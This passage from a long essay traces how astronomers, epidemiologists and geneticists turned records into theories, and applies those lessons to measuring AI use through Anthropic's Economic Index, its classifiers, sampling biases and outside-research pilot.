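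The Harvard group did not know why its order worked. In 1921 the astronomer Megh Nad Saha showed that the order follows from temperature, because more atoms lose electrons in a hotter star, which changes the lines that appear. Hydrogen's visible lines are weak in cool stars, where few atoms have enough energy to produce them. They are strongest in A stars, at around 10,000 degrees, and weaken again in hotter stars, where most hydrogen atoms have lost their electron. Fleming's ranking had therefore put some very hot stars beside much cooler ones.

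Cecilia Payne used Saha's theory in her 1925 doctoral thesis to show that most stars have similar compositions, mainly hydrogen and helium. Someone reading the catalogue without the theory might well have guessed that stars with strong metal lines are made mostly of metal.

The Harvard records also held details that the group noticed but couldn't explain. In 1897 Antonia Maury singled out stars with unusually narrow lines. The astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung proposed in 1905 that these stars are exceptionally luminous. He and Henry Norris Russell each later plotted luminosity against spectral type, in what astronomers now call the Hertzsprung–Russell diagram. It showed that stars of the same type can differ greatly in luminosity. Also in 1897, Pickering found strange lines in the star Zeta Puppis that almost fitted the formula for hydrogen. In 1913 Niels Bohr showed that they came from helium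 atoms that had lost an electron.

Cannon's letters did not record Maury's distinction, and astronomers added a second label for luminosity only in the 1940s. Anyone with only the letters would have lacked this information, but the photographs still showed the widths of the lines.

### Why these records led to a theory

Careful recording doesn't always lead to understanding, even when people keep at it for years. From October 1582 to April 1597, Brahe's household kept a daily weather diary on Hven, without instruments or exact times. It still shows how often the island had wind, rain, snow and fog, but no theory of the weather came out of it. Kepler also recorded the weather for many years and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, took his notes as evidence for astrology. He thought they showed that the Earth, which he regarded as a living being, reacts to the angles between the planets.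 Carelessness can't have been the problem, since he had rejected a good model of Mars over an error of 8 minutes of arc.

The weather differs from planets and stars in several ways that also matter for AI.

Mars follows almost the same path on every orbit, so Kepler could combine sightings taken 687 days apart. Most stars keep the same spectral type for longer than a human lifetime. AI use is much less stable, since new models come out every few months. Between a chat in January and one in June, the model may have changed, the user may have become more practised and the office may have introduced a new rule. Unlike planets, people also change their behaviour when they are measured. If the consulting firm ranks its teams by how often they open the assistant, staff will open it more often.

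Harvard used telescopes on two continents, but it used one photographic method and a small group of people to do the classifying. AI models usually sort AI chats, and researchers replace those models when better ones appear. Survey questions change too, as the Census Bureau's did in 2025.

**Accuracy beyond the current need.** The errors in Brahe's records were many times smaller than the faults he could see in the tables, and he knew roughly how large those errors were. A study of AI use can follow his example by keeping more detail than its current question requires and finding out how often the classifier is wrong. The firm needs only a monthly count of users to track adoption, but it would probably need successive drafts of juniors' reports to notice something unexpected about how they learn.

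Astronomers before Kepler had defined opposition using an average position of the Sun. Kepler wanted to use its actual position, so he had to recalculate the time of each opposition from Brahe's raw records of sightings on the nights around it. He couldn't have done this from a list of the old opposition times. AI companies and employers have good reasons to delete chats, which can contain client secrets and personal details. But if the consulting firm keeps only a total, such as 300 chats for drafting, nobody can later find out how many of the 300 were rehearsals of difficult calls.

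Both astronomical cases turned out to depend on only a few variables. A handful of numbers describes the orbit of Mars. A star's spectrum depends mainly on its temperature and then on its luminosity, which is why a sequence of seven letters could capture so much. The Harvard group couldn't have known this in advance, as it holds partly because stars have very similar compositions, which was not known until Payne's thesis. By contrast, what someone gains from an AI system depends on the task, their skill, the model, their instructions to it, how rushed they are and who checks the result. There may be no single way to order AI uses so that everything else changes smoothly along the sequence. Researchers can at least ask users what they were trying to do, as Koopmans said economists could.

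### What this means for AI records

The firm can't make AI use stable or simple, but it can do something about its instruments, its accuracy and its raw records.

A team studying AI use should keep records that people can sort again later. For example, it could store a random sample of 1,000 chats a month, with names removed and access restricted, along with the date, the user's job and the model version. If it can't keep the text, several narrow labels ("asked for a full draft", "pasted in a client's email") are better than one broad label, because others can recombine them. A category like Fleming's Q, for chats that fit nowhere else, is also useful. If its share rises from 5% to 15%, the list of categories is probably out of date.

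Labels should describe what is in the record and leave the interpretation for later. Maíz Apellániz and colleagues warn about terms like "red supergiant", which can mean either a star with a certain kind of spectrum or a massive star near the end of its life. The two usually coincide, but not always. The labels "asked for a full draft" and "replaced a junior's work" differ in the same way, and a classifier can identify only the first from the record.

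When the firm changes its classifier, it should run the old and new ones on the same chats for at least a month. Suppose that it switches in July:

| Share of chats labelled "drafting" | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| June chats | 30% | 39% |
| July chats | not run | 42% |

If the firm had only the 30% and the 42%, it would report a rise of 12 points. With the new classifier run on both months, the rise is 3 points, and the other 9 come from the change of classifier. Similarly, to join the Census Bureau's old and new survey figures properly, a statistician would need a group of firms that answered both versions of the question at about the same time.

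Every label should also be recorded with the version of the classifier that produced it, including the wording of its instructions. Similarly, when a star's type can change, astronomers record the type it had on a certain date.

Astronomers also define each modern star class by standard stars, so a star belongs to a class if its spectrum looks like theirs. Alpha Piscium has been type A3 V since the 1940s, although temperature estimates for standard stars have changed as the physics improved. The firm could similarly ask a few experienced staff to agree on labels for 200 chats, then run every new classifier on those chats. It would need to add new chats each year, because the 2026 chats will gradually stop resembling how people use AI.

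## Recording how people use AI

Companies that sell AI systems hold the most detailed records of how people use them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published totals from its logs since 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic has changed its methods in nearly every edition and explained many of the changes, so the Index shows how to build a broad record and how such a record can mislead.

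People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and clients, so Anthropic's researchers don't read the conversations used for the Anthropic Economic Index. Claude reads them, and the researchers see only totals. This causes many of the Index's weaknesses.

### From one chat to a published total

The first edition drew on more than four million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, according to Techzine. Anthropic processed them with Clio, a tool now named Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the tool works, and the research database Empirical Economics of AI describes the matching to occupations in step 4.

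1. Draw a random sample of conversations from one product over a set period.
2. Have Claude read each conversation and answer a fixed list of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?"
3. Count the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and sort the lists into groups. Claude then writes a name and a description for each group.
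4. Match each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It holds about 20,000 tasks, so Claude works down from broad categories to narrow ones.
5. Remove identifying details, and drop any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. Publish each group's share of the total.

Suppose a junior at the consulting firm asks Claude to play an angry client so that she can practise a phone call. Very little of her chat survives:

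| Stage | What is left |
|---|---|
| The conversation | The client's name, the disputed figures and 14 messages of practice |
| Claude's answers | Task: practise a difficult call. Purpose: work |
| The group | One of 2,300 chats under "Prepare for difficult professional conversations" |
| The O*NET task | The nearest entry, perhaps one about presenting findings to clients |
| The published total | A tiny addition to that task's share |

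The O*NET step describes tasks and doesn't identify anyone's job. Techzine points out that Anthropic inferred occupations from users' conversations because it didn't know their actual jobs. If a nurse asks Claude to fix a computer program, the Index counts that as a programmer's task.

A share of conversations also needs a baseline. To compare countries, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scores 2.1, so it uses Claude about twice as much as expected for its working-age population.

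### What prompted each change

The first edition left out the API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic's September 2025 edition added business use and figures for more than 150 countries and every US state. These additions filled gaps, and no particular hypothesis seems to have prompted them.

That edition also showed, unexpectedly, that "automation" had overtaken "augmentation". Anthropic had sorted chats into these two categories from the start. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input, while in augmentation, the user learns, checks work or goes back and forth with Claude. "Directive" chats, the purest kind of automation, had risen sharply since January. Anthropic took the shift towards automation as a sign that users were trusting Claude with more. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) reports that the figures had partly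 reversed three months later.

| Share of Claude.ai chats | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | about 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | about 49% | 45% |
| Directive chats only | 27% | 39% | 32% |

Anthropic concluded that the August data had made the change look faster than it was, and suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had encouraged people to work alongside Claude. The features may have had that effect, but three snapshots aren't enough to separate it from the effect of a change in who was using the product.

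The same report introduced five "primitives", basic measures that Anthropic produces by asking Claude questions about each transcript. They cover the skill of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, the autonomy the user gives Claude, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, coursework or personal. Anthropic chose them because they bear on AI's economic effects, so the choice of measures started from theory. For example, an economist who wants to estimate how much of a job AI could take over has to know how often it succeeds as well as how often people try it. But Anthropic recorded all five for every sampled conversation without picking one hypothesis to test.

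Anthropic's June 2026 edition made three more changes and attributes the first two mainly to changes in the product. People were increasingly giving Claude long tasks to carry out alone, so transcripts showed less of what they were doing. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a single human message. Anthropic therefore added a classifier that sorts what each conversation produces into more than 30 categories. It found an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%).

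The second change was to sample continuously. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, and a single week can be unrepresentative. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), the March edition, found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Anthropic presented continuous sampling mainly as a way to see daily and hourly patterns, but avoiding unrepresentative weeks is probably a better reason for it.

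The third change was a survey, and this one did grow out of an earlier descriptive finding. In December 2025 Anthropic had interviewed 81,000 Claude users and found that worries about losing work were concentrated among people early in their careers and in occupations where Claude already did the most. The survey, which began in April 2026, asked users fixed questions about their work and prospects. Anthropic then linked the answers to as many as 20 of each person's sessions and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

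### What turned up without a hypothesis

Continuous sampling showed that people ask Claude for sleep advice most often at around 5 a.m. They ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. The share of personal chats rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about starting a business also peak at weekends, while those about job applications drop.

Some of these findings are trivial, but they can still help to check the instrument. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, conversations with Claude about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on 16 April. Because the deadline is well known, the spike shows that the pipeline can detect a real change in what people are doing and place it on the right day.

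At night and at weekends, work-related chats shift towards the tasks of higher-paid occupations, even when programming and mathematical jobs are excluded. This may be because better-paid people work odd hours more often.

The most useful surprise, I think most readers would agree, concerns managers.

Management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions, although managers make up 7% of American employment and 23% of the survey's respondents. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for other kinds of work, which the classifier assigns to other occupations. Comparing the logs with the survey revealed this mismatch, whereas the logs alone would have made it seem that managers had little use for AI.

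The survey also found that people who delegated whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, contrary to a common worry. Delegating may benefit them, or enthusiasts may both delegate more and be more optimistic. The result was nearly the same after Anthropic adjusted for how long each person had used Claude, but length of use is a rough stand-in for enthusiasm, so the data still fit both explanations. This is the identification problem again.

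Description can also tempt people into forecasts. In January 2026 Anthropic noticed that American states with low Claude use were catching up. It assumed that the gap between each state and the average, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks by the same factor β every three months:

ln(state's index now) = β × ln(state's index three months ago)

An index of 1 means that a state uses Claude in proportion to its population. Anthropic estimated β at about 0.77. With that value, a state that starts with an index of 2 would fall to about 1.09 after two years, because 0.77 to the power of 8 is 0.12, and 2 to the power of 0.12 is 1.09. With β at 0.99, which Anthropic took as typical of important twentieth-century technologies, the same state would need about 17 years to reach 1.4.

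Anthropic estimated that it would take two to five years to reach equal use, and warned that the estimate relied on a change over a single three-month period. With the next edition's data, the estimate rose to five to nine years.

### Who is missing from the logs

People in computer and mathematical occupations, such as programmers, made up roughly 30% of the survey's respondents but hold 4% of American jobs. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population.

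Reweighting can correct part of this. Suppose programmers say that AI could do 50% of their tasks and everyone else says 30%. If programmers make up 30% of respondents, the survey's average would be 0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 30 = 36%. With programmers at their true share of 4%, it would be 0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × 30, or about 31%. But reweighting can't correct for every respondent being a Claude user. A lawyer who uses Claude regularly probably has a higher opinion of it than one who tried it once and gave up, and the survey includes only the regular user.

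The mix of tasks also depends on which product researchers look at. In February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of chats on Claude.ai. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, software development was only 8.7% of use, according to The Decoder. Users also move between products. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Researchers who looked only at Claude.ai might have thought that programmers were losing interest, when much of their work had moved to Claude Code.

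Unlike the logs, official surveys include people and firms that don't use AI, so the US Census Bureau can report that 17% of firms use it. But the Bureau learns almost nothing about what a firm's staff do with AI from a yes-or-no question, and it can't ask about 20,000 tasks. The two kinds of record suit different questions, and it is a mistake to use a company's logs to estimate how many people have adopted AI.

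Anthropic's survey of social scientists shows why it matters to include non-users. Only 20% of the researchers had adopted coding agents, and the rate was twice as high among those with typically male names as among those with typically female names. Neither figure could have come from Claude Code logs, which contain only adopters. In the June edition's linked sample, women were 12% of respondents, but that figure alone doesn't show whether women use Claude less or answer its surveys less.

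### What researchers use Claude for, and what they say matters

*How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, November 2026), led by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff, gives some reason to doubt that people use AI most for the work that matters most. The team examined 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans from August and September. They used one classifier to identify scientific research sessions and a second to assign each one to a field and to one of 7,262 research tasks. They also surveyed 528 scientists about which activities matter most to their results.

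| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses first in importance and data gathering second. These two activities also had the least Claude use relative to the time they take. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanations. Gathering data often means physical work, which Claude can't do. Some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves, or think that AI isn't yet good at it. The classifier also assigns each session only one task, so ideas may come up in sessions filed under another. In a separate sample from Claude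 Science, a product built for researchers, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions.

If scientists don't want help with ideas, the low share will probably last, but if the classifier is missing help they already get, the share is partly a measurement error. The session counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The 528 scientists were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, while computer science was the largest field in the sessions. The research-time figures also come from a dataset built with a language model, as PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, points out. They are a model's estimates of how scientists spend their time, so a time diary kept by scientists could give different figures.

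The pattern seems different in OpenAI's logs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. An earlier OpenAI report, covered in Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), found that fewer scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for analysis and calculations, the top use at Anthropic, than for any other purpose.

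The two companies' users and products differ, but part of the gap could come from how the shares are calculated. Anthropic reports shares of sessions, so heavy users count for more, while Liao and colleagues average over scientists. Suppose one scientist has 90 chats, all about analysis, and another has 10, all about writing. Analysis makes up 90% of the chats but only 50% of the average scientist's use.

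The study also found that scientists exploring research directions often ask the AI to suggest what to investigate, but once they are working on a specific question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. A count of topics would have missed this difference because both uses fall under "developing ideas".

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with 15 million Gemini interactions. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and heavy demand for checking AI output. If ideas are accumulating faster than scientists can test them, low use of AI for generating ideas may matter less than low use for gathering data. The logs alone would not have revealed the backlog, because an untested hypothesis doesn't appear in a chat about something else.

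### When Claude marks its own work

An AI model assigns every label in the Index, and some labels are harder to get right than others. To test the classifier for the study of scientists, Anthropic wrote 5,000 artificial transcripts whose correct labels it already knew. According to PyTorchKR, the classifier got the field right 83% of the time and the specific task 69% of the time. Half of the transcripts contained wording from the label, and without those, accuracy on tasks fell to 64%.

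Totals can be more accurate than the labels behind them because errors can cancel out. Suppose 10 of every 100 sessions are about developing ideas. If the classifier misses three of them and wrongly adds three of the other 90, the total is still 10%. If it misses three and adds none, the total is 7%. When Anthropic repeated its analysis using only the roughly 60% of sessions where the classifier was most confident, the correlations it had reported changed by no more than 0.04. This is reassuring about broad patterns across fields, but a classifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

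Success is harder to judge than topic. The Index counts a conversation as successful if Claude judges that it was. If a consultant asks for a summary, thanks Claude and leaves, the transcript looks like a success, even if a client later finds a wrong figure in the summary. Anthropic says it compared the primitives with outside benchmarks and found them directionally accurate, which supports using them for broad comparisons more than for exact success rates.

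The March edition used this measure to test whether people get better at using Claude with practice. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 after further adjustments for model, country and type of use. Anthropic suggested that people learn by doing, but acknowledged that the data excluded people who signed up early and then stopped using Claude. Experienced users may also write in a way that makes Claude more likely to judge a conversation successful, and these adjustments would not remove that effect.

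Claude also answers questions that a conversation gives it no basis to answer. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running. It might record that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because readers prefer to sit still. Similarly, if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time, and ordinary chats end up in groups with alarming names. Anthropic advises offering a "nothing notable" option, which is similar to the letter Q that Fleming used for stars that fitted no class.

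When Anthropic first checked the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That check covered only the topics of conversations. The tool's published accuracy figures don't cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which nobody checked in the same way.

### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic chooses the Index's questions and sells the product the Index describes. The company has published findings that don't flatter it, including the slower spread across states. But the choice of questions can shape a result even when nobody hides anything. The June survey ended by asking people to "dream big" and describe the AI economy they hoped for in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work in collaboration with AI, and about as many hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Asking what they feared would have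 produced a very different list.

Outsiders mostly can't check AI companies' figures on how people use AI, because the companies tend to publish totals without the records behind them. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, criticizes this practice in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* and releases the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its own tools so that others can classify the queries themselves. The users are researchers who chose a specialist tool, so the data cover a narrow part of AI use.

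Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a different approach, a pilot in which three outside groups set their own questions. The groups were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group received answers about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but the groups could otherwise publish what they liked.

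The Stanford group started from earlier research, which suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes work and keep consequential tasks for themselves. The group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. People did this most when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law and money. In nearly three quarters of conversations, though, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that users' moods were correlated with Claude's behaviour, with people more positive when Claude was warm, but it couldn't tell from the logs which came first. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results rely on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from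 an earlier study and found that the two were correlated.

The studies were not fully independent of Anthropic, which chose research groups it already knew and paid for the computing. Anthropic left out customers on business plans, so the staff of a firm like the consultancy would not appear in the data if their employer had bought the licences. It also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mostly because they described ways around Claude's safeguards.

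The largest limit was that the outside researchers never saw a conversation, so badly worded questions were hard to detect. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewording questions over several weeks, but the outside groups would have needed another privacy review for each new round. They instead tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats that they could read. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording was faulty.

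Each study also drew a new random sample, so researchers could not follow the same users from one month to the next. They would need to do so to find out whether people delegate more as they gain experience.

Most of these restrictions exist to protect privacy, and Anthropic had outsiders test that protection. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published data and failed, although it did link one group of conversations to a well-known open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum size of a group substantially. This will protect users better but also remove the rarest uses from the record, and new uses of AI are usually rare at first.

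## Finding causes in population data: cholera, genes and AI incidents

Usage logs might show that clients complain more in the months when staff use an AI assistant most, but that wouldn't prove the assistant causes the complaints. Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, have faced this problem since the nineteenth century, usually without being able to run experiments. Some have started from broad records and others from a suspected cause, and both approaches have misled careful researchers.

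### Farr's law of elevation

Cholera killed more than 53,000 people in England in 1849, and William Farr had a record of nearly all of them. Farr was in charge of statistics at the General Register Office, which registered deaths for the government. For each death, a local registrar wrote down the person's name, sex, age and occupation, and the time, place and cause. London's registrars sent in their cholera deaths every week, and every day when the epidemic was at its worst.

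Farr published his report on the epidemic in 1852. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, describes 300 pages of tables, charts and maps, with a 100-page introduction in which Farr compared deaths with age, sex, temperature, rainfall, wind, crowding, property values and even the day of the week. In London, one factor stood out: the higher a district was above the Thames, the fewer of its people died. Farr wrote the relation as a formula:

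C = C′ × (e′ + 12.8) ÷ (e + 12.8)

C is the number of cholera deaths per 10,000 people at a height of e feet above the river's high-water mark, and C′ is the number at another height, e′. If 99 people in 10,000 die at 10 feet, the formula gives 99 × 22.8 ÷ 102.8, or 22, at 90 feet. The formula fitted the register closely:

| Height in feet | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
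| Deaths per 10,000, from the formula | 174 | 99 | 53 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| Deaths per 10,000, observed | 177 | 102 | 65 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 7 |

Farr gave the 12.8 a physical meaning. If Londoners lived on average about 13 feet above the ground, because houses have upper floors, then deaths were inversely proportional to the height at which people lived.

The law fit the common medical view that epidemics came from bad air. According to extracts from the report in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, Farr thought that rotting matter collected on the low ground by the river and gave off vapours, which thinned as they rose. He left open whether the poison entered the body through air or water, but he treated sewage in the river mainly as another source of vapour.

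The law also held for data that Farr had not used to build it. Liverpool's medical officer grouped his city's districts by elevation and found the same pattern. Cholera returned to London in 1853 and 1854. *Results of the Cholera in 1854*, a notice from March 1855, reported that insurance prices based on the 1849 deaths would have been right for the new epidemic. Insuring a life for £1,000 would have cost £12 for someone living below 20 feet and £2 for someone living above 100 feet.

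Farr's law predicted cholera deaths well enough for an insurer, but it pointed to the wrong cause. People in the low districts of south London drank water from the stretch of the Thames that received the city's sewage. Higher districts tended to have cleaner water, so the table of deaths by height fitted both bad air and dirty water as explanations. A government that believed in bad air would have spent its money on removing smells while the water companies went on pumping contaminated water into people's homes.

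### Snow's two water companies

John Snow, a London doctor, started with the symptoms of cholera. The disease begins in the gut, whereas most epidemic diseases begin with general symptoms such as fever. Snow inferred that patients swallow the poison, that it multiplies inside them and leaves in their diarrhoea, and that sewage in drinking water would then spread it. He published the theory in 1849.

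To test whether water or bad air spread cholera, Snow needed places where low ground and contaminated water did not occur together. *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (Snow, 1855) cites Wolverhampton and Merthyr Tydfil, which were among the highest towns in the kingdom but had suffered badly several times. Bethlehem Hospital and the Queen's Prison stood on low ground surrounded by cholera, but they had their own deep wells and almost escaped the disease.

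A business decision gave Snow a much better test. In 1849 the two firms that supplied much of south London, the Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, both drew water from the dirty part of the Thames. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its works upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while its rival did not move. The two had once competed for customers, so their pipes ran down the same streets and next-door neighbours often had different suppliers. When cholera came back in July 1854, Snow worked as follows.

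1. He obtained the addresses of people who had died of cholera from the General Register Office.
2. He visited the houses to find out which company supplied the water. Many tenants had no idea, because their landlords paid the bill.
3. If nobody could show him a receipt, he took a sample and tested it for salt. The Southwark and Vauxhall water contained 37.9 grains a gallon and the Lambeth water 0.95.
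4. He divided each company's deaths by the number of houses it supplied, which the companies had reported to Parliament.

A colleague, John Joseph Whiting, made similar visits in districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall Company served. The University of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"* reproduces the result for the first seven weeks:

| Water supply | Cholera deaths | Houses | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
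|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 1,263 | 40,046 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 98 | 26,107 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 1,422 | 256,423 | 59 |

(The last rate should be 55, going by the counts beside it.)

Snow's comparison was strong because the two companies' customers were alike. Each company supplied rich and poor, in large houses and small ones, and neighbours breathed the same air at the same elevation. If bad air caused cholera, customers of both companies should have died at the same rate. Few had picked their supplier for health reasons, because the owner or occupier had usually chosen it years earlier, when both companies sold dirty water. The split was therefore close to a random assignment of houses.

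Snow also had figures from before the change. In 1849 the parish of Christchurch had slightly more cholera than neighbouring St Saviour's. By 1853 the Lambeth Company supplied most of Christchurch with its new, cleaner water, while St Saviour's still relied entirely on the Southwark and Vauxhall Company. That year cholera killed 43 people per 100,000 in Christchurch and 227 in St Saviour's. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. In *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'*, Coleman repeated the work with modern methods and agreed with Snow that water was the main cause.

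Snow's famous table doesn't use the natural experiment that made his case so convincing, a flaw that a reviewer, E. A. Parkes, noticed only on a second reading. Snow knew how many houses each company supplied in total, but not how many it supplied in the districts where the pipes ran side by side. His rates therefore cover all the customers of both companies, including those in districts that only one company served, where housing, income and elevation may have been different.

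He fixed this two years later. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), Snow used new counts of houses to calculate rates for the 21 sub-districts he had investigated himself, where the Lambeth Company had customers. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, cholera killed 47 in every 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers there and 7 in every 10,000 Lambeth customers. Two modern critics, Koch and Denike, dispute the 1856 study, but Coleman (2023) argues in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* that they misread the historical record and altered Snow's data.

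An official inquiry led by John Simon found a smaller gap. Simon's staff compared the companies' lists of houses with the register of deaths, without visiting anyone. They arrived at 125 and 37 deaths per 10,000 people, against Snow's 160 and 27 for the whole 1854 epidemic. Snow blamed errors in matching deaths to houses. Many poor streets had irregular house numbers or none, and people often gave the registrar the wrong number. Far more people had died in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, so most errors assigned one of that company's deaths to the other.

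Mislabelled AI use can hide a difference in the same way. Suppose clients complain about 10% of the reports that staff write with an assistant and 40% of those they write without it. If one report in ten in each group is mislabelled, the measured rates would be 13% and 37%, and a fourfold difference would look less than threefold.

### What each man needed from the other

Snow depended on Farr's office for the names and addresses of the dead. Farr may also have given him the idea for the study. In October 1853 Farr's office asked every water company where it got its water, and in November Farr published a table of deaths by water supply, which probably drew Snow's attention to south London.

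Farr needed Snow because the register did not record each household's water supply. Farr could compare whole districts, but not neighbours who drank from different pipes. In August 1854 Snow showed him the results from two sub-districts, where 38 of 44 deaths had been in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and four in houses supplied by Lambeth. Farr then had registrars across south London record the water supply of every house where someone died of cholera.

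When cholera returned in 1866, after Snow's death, Farr's mortality figures soon showed a cluster of deaths among customers of the East London Waterworks Company. Farr published the figures and pressed for an investigation, and officials found that the company had been illegally pumping from a contaminated reservoir. He now ranked water far above air as a route for the disease. But he never gave up his elevation law, because he couldn't believe such a close fit was a coincidence.

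Most doctors in the 1850s trusted Farr more than Snow, partly out of prejudice but also because Snow played down other explanations and ignored awkward evidence. Parkes recalled, for example, that people had tasted cholera patients' discharges in 1832 without falling ill. Eyler considers Farr the more open-minded of the two, and thinks modern readers forgive the gaps in Snow's argument because they know he was right, which readers at the time did not.

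### Candidate genes for depression

Depression researchers also began with a plausible theory. *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* cites a pooled analysis of five twin studies, with more than 21,000 people, that put the genetic contribution to the illness at 37%. Reading a large part of each person's genome was too expensive at first, so researchers chose "candidate" genes that seemed likely to matter. A popular choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. They compared how often a variant of the gene occurred in people with and without depression.

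The review *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 a search for studies linking genes to depression returned more than 1,500 articles, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Their results rarely agreed, and pooling the studies did not settle much. For the best-known variant of the serotonin transporter gene, three of the five pooled analyses the review lists were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The largest of the five covered 6,836 patients and suggested that the variant raised the odds of depression by about 9%.

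Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested 18 genes, each of which researchers had already studied at least ten times for a link to depression. In samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, they found no clear evidence of such a link for any of the genes. As a group, the 18 were no more closely associated with depression than other genes were. They concluded that the early hypotheses had been wrong and that most of the published associations were probably false positives.

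Simple arithmetic shows how a field can fill up with false positives. Suppose researchers test 1,000 genetic variants, ten of which really affect depression, in studies so small that they detect a real effect only one time in five.

- Of the ten real effects, the researchers find two.
- Of the 990 variants that do nothing, about 50 pass the 5% test by chance.

If journals publish the positive results, about 96% of them are false. Researchers can make this worse by trying several outcomes and several ways of grouping people, because each extra analysis can produce another false positive. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, describes these practices as common in studies of how candidate genes interact with a person's circumstances.

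Snow and the candidate-gene researchers both tested a stated hypothesis. But Snow based his on what cholera visibly does to the body, and it predicted a difference between neighbours that bad air couldn't explain. He found an eightfold difference. The gene researchers were choosing among about 20,000 genes with only a partial understanding of depression, and looking for effects too small for their samples to detect.

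### Scanning the whole genome

In a genome-wide scan, researchers test common variants along the whole genome instead of choosing a gene in advance. This amounts to about a million separate tests. At the 5% level, a million tests of variants that do nothing would give about 50,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore divide 0.05 by a million and count a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests (p < 0.00000005), which keeps the risk of even one false alarm in the whole scan to about 5%.

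A study needs about five times as many people at this threshold as at 5% to have the same chance of detecting a given effect. Researchers reached such numbers by pooling data from many countries. Their scans have now linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect. Matthew Keller, the senior researcher on the 2019 study, said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through very many variants. Picking one promising gene worked so badly for the same reason.

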